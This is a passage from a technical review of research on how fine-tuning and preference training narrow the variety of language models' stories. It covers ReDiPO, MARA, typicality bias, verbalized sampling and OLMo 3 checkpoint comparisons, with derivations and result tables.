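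### ReDiPO: answers from the base model

DivPO can only choose among answers that the chat model still produces. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) introduces ReDiPO, a method that searches the base model for answers the chat model no longer produces. ReDiPO draws 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the chat model. The chat model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style while keeping their content. Filters then remove unsafe and poor answers.

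The remaining answers form pairs with similar quality scores. In each pair, the preferred answer is the one further from its nearest neighbour among all the answers to that prompt. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on only the quarter of the pairs with the largest difference in this distance. Because both answers in a pair are about equally good, the model mainly learns to prefer the less common one.

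Samuel and colleagues used about 5,500 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. They then counted the distinct answers in ten on NoveltyBench:

| Model | Base | Chat | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO recovered more than half of the difference between the chat model and the base model in every case. DivPO did not help, though it had in Lanchantin and colleagues' results. Asked ten times to invent a monster for a game about a child in an underground world, the Qwen chat model kept describing the ghost of a lost child, with names such as Hollow Echo and Hollow Glimmer. The ReDiPO version invented ten different kinds of monster, including a spider with a stone body, though at least one still came from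 a lost child.

Losses in other abilities were mostly small. The largest was for Llama, whose accuracy in following instructions that a program can check fell from 74% to 68%.

Samuel and colleagues then tested the method on OLMo with parts removed. Without the rewriting step, the count was 6.64 instead of 7.43. With randomly chosen pairs it was 5.76, hardly better than the chat model's 5.57, even though the pool still contained answers from the base model. Varied answers may still be useful as demonstrations, because random pairs give DPO no consistent preference to learn, whereas SFT on the same answers would have raised the probability of all of them.

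They also compared ReDiPO with DDPO on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 prompts from WritingPrompts. DDPO gave more distinct answers (6.83 against 5.88), but its accuracy on the checkable instructions was 57%, compared with 82% for ReDiPO. DDPO learned from Reddit stories and ReDiPO from answers written by models, so DDPO's lower accuracy may have come from the Reddit data, the weighting or both.

### SFT with several references

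Ordinary SFT on several demonstrations per prompt tests the single-reference explanation more directly than preference training, which always involves at least two answers per prompt. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) used this kind of SFT for factual questions.

They wanted to make fabrication easier to detect. If a model says that the capital of Canada is Toronto, then Montreal, then Vancouver, it is evidently guessing. A common detection method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. It fails when the model repeats a wrong answer. For about 12% of its wrong answers on one dataset, Llama 3 8B gave the same answer in all ten samples.

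For each question, a language model reworded the correct answer several times, and a check removed any set whose answers differed in meaning. SFT then used all the versions, averaging the loss over them. Compared with SFT on one answer, this made wrong answers easier to detect in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy was also higher in eight of the nine, though often still lower than before fine-tuning.

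Entropy rose for correct answers too, but more for wrong ones. Training on reworded references therefore led to answers with different meanings mainly where the model did not know the right one. This suggests that several references can stop SFT from making a model too certain of one answer, which could also help in fiction. But these references differed only in wording, like Khayrallah and Sedoc's paraphrased replies in dialogue. A story model needs references with different plots. Li and colleagues had good reason to exclude references with different content, because for a factual question those would be wrong answers.

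### More genres, with one answer each

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion*, kept one answer per prompt and widened the range of prompts. They built about 50,000 examples in 13 genres, including rap, film scripts, speeches and game design. One language model wrote the requests, using Reddit prompts for ideas and lists of each genre's conventions, and another wrote the answers.

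As the number of genres in the SFT data increased, so did the number of distinct answers in ten on NoveltyBench:

| Genres in training | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 3.87 | 3.93 | 4.26 | 4.56 | 4.81 |

A model can thus give more varied answers to the same prompt after training on one reference per prompt, even when a single model wrote all the references. This is what we would expect from section 2 if the trained model generalises across prompts.

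The cause is less certain. Most genres had 3,389 examples each, so if every added genre brought its own examples, the models trained on more genres also had more training data. The starting point is also unclear, because Chang and colleagues describe it both as zero genres and as training on stories alone. Even when training included all the genres, more than half of the answers repeated another in substance.

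### Novels by one writer

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested demonstrations of much higher literary quality. Three chat models and 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers then judged passages other than their own, without knowing who or what had produced them.

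When the chat models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, these expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. According to their statistical model, the experts now had a 58% chance of choosing the machine's passage for quality and a 74% chance of choosing it for likeness to the author. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal and describes how it shook the writers' confidence in their own taste.

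Fine-tuning also removed many signs of machine writing. A detection program flagged 97% of the passages produced by prompting alone as machine-written, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained a significant part of readers' preferences. Fine-tuning on authors with more published text did not give better results.

These are good reasons to think that the usual style of chat models comes from their training data and that SFT can replace it. They are weaker evidence about originality. The passages were novel compared with ordinary chatbot prose, but the aim was to resemble an existing author as closely as possible. The prompts also specified the content in detail, which left the model little plot to invent. And Chakrabarty and colleagues compared single passages, not several answers to one prompt, so they could have missed it if a model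 trained on one novelist wrote beautifully but told much the same story every time.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared one reference per prompt with several in fiction while keeping the total number of demonstrations equal. The data exist. At least a quarter of the prompts in Chung and colleagues' training set, or about 24,000, have four or more stories. An experimenter could take 20,000 of these and train three copies of a base model with ordinary SFT:

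| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Passes | Stories seen, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 4 | 20,000 |

The stories should be chosen at random from those available, because choosing by votes could reduce their variety. Each model would then write ten stories for each of several hundred new prompts, sampling at temperature 1 without excluding rare tokens. Readers would count the distinct plots and rate the quality of whole stories, and do the same for ten human stories per prompt.

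If single references reduce variety by themselves, the model with four stories per prompt should write more distinct plots than the model with 20,000 prompts. If the argument in section 2 is right, the model with four stories per prompt should show equal or less variety, since new prompts supply at least as much information as more answers to old ones. If only the third model lost variety, the cause would be repeated training on the same stories.

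Repeating the experiment with stories by one chat model would test the effect of uniform writing. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) points out that instruction datasets often reuse each other's prompts, so several model-written answers to the same prompt are already easy to find. If all three models trained on human stories came close to human variety, but the models trained on the chat model's stories did not, the number of references would matter much less than who wrote them.

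## 2025: does preference training reduce the variety of good writing?

Most of the preference-training methods in section 5 added weights or special pairs to stop a model from favouring its most common stories. In 2025, one group of researchers attributed this tendency to the training objective, and another attributed it to the tastes of the people who judge the answers. A third group asked whether the lost variety was worth having. They counted only differences between good outputs and reported that preference-trained models scored higher on this measure.

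### The best possible result of RLHF

RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing story y, R(y) the story's reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

To solve this, define another distribution,

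p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log [p*(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels p₀ and leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The KL divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the optimum. Each story's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). DPO targets the same optimum, which is why its loss contains β log [p_θ / p_SFT] in place of a reward.

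Suppose the starting model writes a doormat story and a frozen-lake story with 50% probability each, the doormat story scores 0.2 higher, and β is 0.05. At the optimum, the doormat story is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other, which gives 98% and 2%. This shift raises the average reward by about 0.10 and the penalty by only 0.03. The reward scale is illustrative, because only the reward gap divided by β affects how far the probabilities shift. If β were 0.5, the same gap would give 60% and 40%.

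If the two stories have equal rewards, their ratio stays the same whatever the value of β. A model that starts with 90% doormat stories and 10% lake stories should therefore end with the same split.

### An objective that asks for uniformity

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from this formula that losing variety is often the correct solution to the problem researchers set. They describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that started out equally probable. Better optimisation would only bring the model closer to this result. When rewards are equal, rare answers still do not become more likely relative to common ones.

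*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. This is true, but in practice the model will never generate a story with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach. For example, Kirk and colleagues found less variety with a larger β, where the formula predicts more. GX-Chen and colleagues' small simulations agreed with the formula, but their simplest test on a language model did not. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2", so perfect training would have kept the model's original ratio of 1s to 2s. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer. In most of those runs it was 1, which the model had preferred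 from the start, but in the others it was 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplified model, training pushes each outcome by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose that 60% of a model's stories end at a doormat, 20% end at a lake and 20% are unfinished, and that finished stories earn 1 and unfinished ones 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both endings have an advantage of 0.2. But the doormat ending gets a push of 0.12 and the lake ending only 0.04, so doormat endings increasingly outnumber lake endings, although both earn the same reward. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. However, their proof covers training on reward alone, and a KL penalty pulls the ratio of doormat to lake endings back towards its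 starting value.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied. It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as its anchor, z, the good answer that the starting model finds most probable. Every good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + β log [p₀(z) / p₀(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the example with 90% doormats and 10% lakes, the lake story's reward rises by 0.05 × ln 9, or about 0.11, and the optimum becomes an even split between the two.

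In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with an ordinary reward model and tested it on creative questions. The table shows results for GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, and for MARA with each direction of the KL penalty.

| Model | Test reward | Variety of wording (EAD) | Variety of meaning (embeddings) | Distinct answers |
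|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of wording, but it did not restore the variety of meaning, as measured by embeddings. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, and only the forward version's lead is large relative to that error. GRPO and RLOO barely changed the count, a much smaller effect than the paper's title suggests.

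Sinha and colleagues propose a different correction, which divides each outcome's reward by how often the outcome occurs. They tested it on grids, reasoning puzzles and molecules. Using it for fiction would require a rule for when two stories count as the same outcome, because almost every text is unique.

### How the target differs from that of SFT

SFT minimises the forward divergence KL(q ‖ p), where q is the demonstrators' distribution (section 2). RLHF minimises the reverse divergence KL(p ‖ p*), as the derivation shows. The two methods differ in both direction and target, and researchers disagree about which difference matters more.

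Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence used in training. Reverse KL averages over what the model writes, so it penalizes the model heavily for writing something that the target nearly excludes, but little for never writing one of the target's many good answers. Forward KL penalizes such omissions (section 2).

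GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction of the KL divergence matters only if the model cannot match the target. A flexible model that reaches zero divergence has copied the target exactly, whichever direction training used. If the target is 98% doormats, forward KL will also produce 98% doormats. Minimising forward KL towards p* is the same as SFT on stories sampled from p*. On this view, SFT on an even mixture of doormats and lakes preserves variety because its target is even.

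Real models match their targets only approximately, so the direction may still matter. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for answers that are either valid or invalid. Suppose a model can learn only two policies. One writes varied stories, of which 99% are valid, and has a KL divergence of 1 nat from the starting model. The other writes one safe story that is always valid, at a divergence of 5 nats. The safe policy gains 0.01 in reward and incurs an extra penalty of 4β, so training favours it whenever β is below 0.0025. A model that matched its target exactly could be both varied and always valid.

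### Raters who prefer the familiar

Equal rewards would at least preserve the starting model's variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers do not get equal rewards, because people prefer text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, ε is noise, and p₀ is the base model, whose probabilities stand in for familiarity. The weight α is positive if raters favour familiar text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

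p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When answers are equally good, only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. It works like a low temperature applied to whole answers. With γ at 2, three equally good plots that started with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% would end at 91%, 7% and 2%. MARA has the opposite effect because it adds reward for improbable answers.

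Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When an answer went from less probable than the other answer in its pair to more probable, a shift of two standard deviations, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

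In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 judged the answers in one of these, UltraFeedback, so that result is not evidence about human taste. The answers in each HelpSteer pair are equally correct but not necessarily equally good, and the more familiar ones may have been clearer.

The size of the effect on stories is much less certain than its existence. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.05, the formula gives a γ of 12.4, which would turn a 90/10 split between two plots into near certainty. If the bias depends on the average per token, γ for a 500-token story is about 1.02, and the split barely changes, to 90.4/9.6. Raters may dislike unfamiliar plots more strongly than this, but a test on token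 probabilities in general chat data can't show whether they do.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once, for example five stories, each with its probability. The researchers reason that even a model that tends to write the same story has to write different ones when the prompt asks for a distribution.

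They gave several models the opening "Without a goodbye," and asked for a story. In the three published examples from ordinary prompting, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed. Verbalized sampling produced an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses at the turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

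| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities made little difference on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o generated up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the possible ones without probabilities and 87% with them. The probabilities seemed to help more with poems and stories. Asking for several answers at once lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

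These results show that a model can still write stories it rarely gives as its first answer. They don't test the typicality theory, because asking for a list would help regardless of why the model favoured one story.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured poem diversity at successive stages of training Tülu 3 70B. It fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout post-training. DPO nearly halved the remaining diversity, but SFT caused the larger drop, which typicality bias in preference data cannot explain because it came before preference training.

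### Counting only what is good

Some of the base model's 45.4% may have come from poems nobody would want. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such variety is worthless and propose measuring "effective semantic diversity", which counts only differences between good outputs.

The researchers developed the idea using programs, because a computer can check both their quality and their meaning. Each of 108 tasks described an input and left open what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned a result. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs. Preference-trained models scored higher than SFT models on effective diversity because more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, theirs were more repetitive.

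The code scores are flawed because the published formula counts a working program and a broken one as a distinct pair. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.0% although only 11.9% of its programs worked, so some of its score must have come from these mixed pairs. The comparison of valid programs alone avoids this problem.

For fiction, Shypula and colleagues used 100 prompts from WritingPrompts and had GPT-4.1-mini judge quality and similarity. There was no pass mark in the main test. The score for two stories a and b was

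quality(a) × quality(b) × [1 − similarity(a, b)]

with everything on a scale from 0 to 1. A weak story therefore earns little credit however unusual it is. These are the averages, as percentages, for the Llama 3.1 family when the prompt included no examples:

| Model | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| 8B SFT | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
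| 8B DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| 8B PPO | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |
| 70B base | 56 | 60 | 18.0 |
| 70B SFT | 68 | 57 | 22.8 |
| 70B DPO | 90 | 25 | 17.9 |
| 70B PPO | 92 | 21 | 16.0 |

The score counts quality twice, so low quality reduces the 8B base model's effective diversity by about nine tenths. SFT improves quality enough to double the model's effective diversity, even though it makes the stories more alike. Preference training after SFT improves quality again but also makes the stories more similar. These two effects roughly cancel at 8B, while at 70B the loss of difference outweighs the gain in quality.

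This table does not match Shypula and colleagues' summary, which reports that preference training clearly increased effective diversity in creative writing compared with SFT. For reinforcement learning against SFT, they report a very large effect with a p-value of 0.008. To produce that result over nine comparisons, the reinforcement learning model would have to score higher than SFT in almost all of them. In their published scores, it scores higher in four, and its average is slightly lower than SFT's.

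A smaller test used ten other creative prompts and a hard pass mark of 0.5. Preference-trained models as a group did better than SFT models, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.050), and the advantage of reinforcement learning alone was not statistically significant. Overall, there is good evidence that post-training increases effective diversity over base models, especially for small models, but the fiction results show little clear difference between preference training and SFT.

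Wording became consistently more varied in creative writing after preference training. The increase was tiny, with the 70B SFT model in the table scoring 98.4 on EAD and the 70B PPO model 98.9, because nearly every four-word sequence in a pair of stories is unique anyway. Shypula and colleagues write that syntax also became more varied in creative writing, but they measured syntax only in programs, where it became less varied.

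### Does a quality threshold suit fiction?

Preference training with a KL penalty can make a model write more good stories and yet repeat itself more, because the optimal model reweights each story's original probability by exp(reward/β). This makes incoherent stories, which have very low rewards, very unlikely. It also magnifies small differences in reward between good stories, so the model favours some of them over others. Whether readers get more distinct good stories depends on how many stories they ask for.

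Suppose 30% of a varied model's stories are good, and these are spread evenly over 20 plots, while 90% of a reliable model's stories are good but spread evenly over only five. In a batch of five stories, the varied model produces an average of 1.5 distinct good plots and the reliable model 3.1. In a batch of 32, the varied model averages 7.7 and the reliable model 5.0, which is nearly all of its plots. The reliable model is therefore better for a parent who wants a bedtime story, while the varied model is better for an editor who will read 32 stories and throw away 22.

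The best argument for a threshold is that fiction has failures too. A story that stops following its premise or ends in the middle of a sentence will be far from every other story in an embedding, and a measure that counts this distance as variety will give broken models higher scores. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, for example, got mostly unfinished stories from DDPO (section 5). Most people also read one or two answers, not 32, so the share of good ones matters to them.

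However, stories have no quality test as clear as whether a program runs. GPT-4.1-mini scored readability, structure, grammar and originality together, so a rough story with a new idea could score below a polished but clichéd one. Language model judges are also poor at recognising creativity (section 1), and if they give higher scores to the polished style that preference training produces, the quality weights will favour preference-trained models for the wrong reason. The score also fails to value exceptional work properly, because a high average does not guarantee the few outstanding stories an anthology needs. Nor would readers who each see only one story notice a loss of variety, so a million people could receive the same competent story and might all be satisfied.

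Shypula and colleagues compared only the good outputs from each model for programs, but not for fiction, so their fiction averages don't show whether preference training made good stories less varied. In the 70B family, the difference between stories was 57% after SFT and 25% after DPO. If a quarter of the SFT model's stories were failures that resembled nothing else, those failures alone could account for the gap, and its good stories would be no more varied than the DPO model's. If nearly all its stories were acceptable, preference training removed more than half of the variety in good writing. To settle this, human readers would have to discard the bad stories from both models and count the distinct plots in equal numbers of the rest.

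## 2026: tracing the loss of variety stage by stage in open models

By the end of 2025, results conflicted on which stage of post-training removes the most variety. Kirk and colleagues had found a large loss from RLHF, but in Tülu 3 70B the variety of poems fell most during SFT. These studies differed in training data as well as methods, so the data might explain the conflict. Testing this requires models that start from the same base and go through the same stages but are trained on different data, with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each stage.

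The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released such models in its OLMo 3 family, along with their training data. Researchers could now ask which data reduced variety and at which stage, not just which method did. They could also search the training data for the stories a model kept repeating. Asking about the data fits the conclusion of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that SFT has no built-in tendency towards too little or too much variety.

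### One recipe, two sets of data

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. One is the base model. Three belong to the Think line, which reasons in writing before it answers, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained with RL directly from the base model.

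The SFT data for Think contained about 2.3 million examples, with answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's had about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, mostly with 500 prompts each, and sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. They removed the written reasoning and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

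| Line | Tasks | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | All 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | All 15 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think | Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct | Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |

Averaged over all tasks, nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during SFT, while a substantial part of Instruct's came during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influence the stage at which the loss occurs. In their view, the answers Think learned to copy from two similar teachers were so narrow that DPO had little variety left to remove.

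For stories, the two lines hardly differ. Each lost about half of its variety during SFT and less than a tenth during DPO. The other open-ended tasks show the same pattern. Averaged over stories, general instructions, contested topics and requests from real users, SFT removed 60% of the base model's variety in Think and 56% in Instruct, and DPO removed 9% in Instruct. The overall averages differ mainly because of summaries, mathematics, factual questions and one of the coding tasks.

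The story prompts came from WritingPrompts. By the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones. The score fell to 2.9 after SFT in Think and 3.2 in Instruct, and both lines finished at 2.6. The Vendi score used the same embeddings as the average distance, so it is not independent confirmation.

SFT also brought most of the improvement in quality. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the Instruct model's stories to the base model's in 93.1% of comparisons after SFT and 97.3% at the end of training, and Think also finished at 97.3%. Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless. Its stories scored only 0.23 on EAD, a length-adjusted measure of variety in wording, against about 0.80 for the final models, which suggests that it often repeated itself. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers in mathematics, 57–64% of the loss of variety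 remained. They could not do the same for stories, which have no correct answers.

### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and about 100% on stories. The story result is weak evidence that RL is harmless to fiction, because the training had probably changed the models' story writing very little. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

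General instructions are a better test because one of the RL-Zero models did improve at them. That model, trained on a general mix of rewards, beat the base model in 77% of comparisons but kept only 49% of the base model's variety. Two others, trained on code and on following precise instructions, kept about 55%, with little or no gain in quality. RL can therefore narrow a model's answers even without training on demonstrations.

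### Why the two lines are not a controlled experiment

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. Instruct's average loss of 38% is therefore a loss of 62% followed by a recovery of 24 percentage points. On stories, the loss was 56% and the recovery only 7 points. No checkpoint shows what would have happened if the broader data had come first.

The recovery shows that SFT can increase the variety of a narrowed model. But the datasets differed in more than the number of teachers. Instruct's data also left out the written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, and either change could have affected variety.

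Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering was narrowing the Think models' output by making the models skip it. They report that variety did not recover on any task. This is nearly right for stories, where the final model's score rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.540 for the base model. But for summaries of Reddit posts, their published score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have been of little use. The test also cannot show how earlier training on written reasoning had affected the model.

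Both lines finished with almost the same variety on stories, 0.199 for Think and 0.202 for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when variety disappears and how sharply, but not how much remains at the end. If so, broader demonstrations would help little when the same later stages follow. But the two lines shared their first round of SFT, most of their DPO prompts and their RL method, so one would expect them to finish with similar variety. Neither line used demonstrations written mainly by people, or several answers per prompt.

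### The same models at a higher temperature

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared plots instead of distances between whole texts. A judge reads a story and two candidates written for the same prompt, then picks the candidate whose narrative is closer to the first story. Self-similarity is how often the judge picks the candidate from the same source as the first story when the other comes from a different source.

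The study used 44 Reddit prompts, with stories by people and by ten models, including the three post-trained Instruct checkpoints. Software made most of the comparisons, judging stories by their themes, actions and outcomes, and it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Human self-similarity was 30.8%, which means a person's story usually resembled a model's story more than another person's. The Instruct checkpoint taken after SFT scored 62.6%, the lowest of the ten models. A separate test with GPT-5 as the judge also gave that checkpoint the lowest score, while the DPO and RL checkpoints scored high.

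Thennal D K and Hatzel then varied the temperature, using a third automatic judge. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the SFT model's self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, while that of the DPO and RL models hardly changed.

Sampling temperature affects the table above, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at 0.6. A low temperature hides variety that an SFT model still has, but makes less difference to a model that has been through DPO. At a temperature of 1, the loss during SFT would probably look smaller and the loss during DPO larger. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements near that setting only for the base model, whose score on stories rose from 0.540 to 0.588. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the base model because its stories were incoherent, so they couldn't measure how much plot variety SFT had already removed.

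### Theme, emotion and style

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) looked at what changes within a story. Li, Zhu and colleagues collected 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, taken before post-training and after each of SFT, DPO and RL, wrote the rest five times each. The researchers compared these endings with the author's own.

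To measure movement between themes, Li and colleagues embedded every sentence and calculated the distance from each one to the next. They divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A passage that describes a key in a lock for three sentences and then jumps to a childhood winter scores high, while one that shifts by the same amount with every sentence scores low.

A classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence. For style, Li and colleagues used embeddings designed to ignore content. They measured how far the model's style was from human style, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) described in section 4, and how much style varied between stories. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

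| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Distance from human style (MMD²) | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
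| Variance of style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The unevenness of theme was 8.0% below the human level in the base model, 15.1% below after SFT and 22.2% below after DPO. SFT and DPO widened the gap by about the same amount, and RL did not widen it further.

Emotion changed differently. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41.0% of the sentences in human endings and 79.2% in the base model's. Their share fell to 36.6% after SFT, the closest any checkpoint came to the human figure, and to 20.7% in the final model. Li and colleagues write that the final model was further from human writing than the base model on conflict, on surprise and curiosity, and on neutral sentences, but their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only by a small margin.

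They also compared base and chat versions of three models from other companies. On *The New Yorker*, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 67.6% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5 32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55.1% to 32.8% for Gemma 3 12B. All three chat models were closer than their base models to the human share of 41.0%. The very muted emotion of the final OLMo model may therefore come from its particular preference training.

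### A change of prompt between base model and SFT

The base model received only the opening of each story. From SFT onwards, the models received a chat prompt with instructions to act as a fiction writer, keep the same style and finish the story in about a given number of words. Li and colleagues therefore treat the change from base model to SFT as the combined effect of training and the new prompt.

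The base model's text was also odd in ways that inflate variety. Its *New Yorker* endings averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings. Li and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 1.2, which may have been too high for a base model. Much of its sixfold variance in style could be disorder that readers would not mind losing.

The step from SFT to DPO doesn't have this problem, because both models received the same prompt. Li and colleagues compared the five endings written for the same opening and found that the variance in style was 83% of the base model's after SFT and about 40% after DPO and RL. The later stages therefore removed more stylistic variety than SFT did, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed more variety from stories as a whole.

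Several differences between the studies could explain this. Half a story already fixes much of the plot, so SFT has less content to narrow. Li and colleagues also used a larger model and twice the temperature. The higher temperature would reveal more of the variety remaining after SFT if the 32B model responds to temperature as the 7B model did.

The final model also wrote in nearly the same way whatever story it was continuing. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the three collections in the human endings, but by only 3.3 points in the final model's. The largest difference in style between collections, measured by MMD², fell from 0.61 to 0.01. Because the prompt had asked the model to match each story's style, this is clear evidence that variety was lost across prompts. Kirk and colleagues had found only weak evidence of this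 loss in summaries. *The New Yorker* lost the most because its human stories were furthest from the model's usual style. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the endings felt flat.

### Looking for lighthouses in the training data

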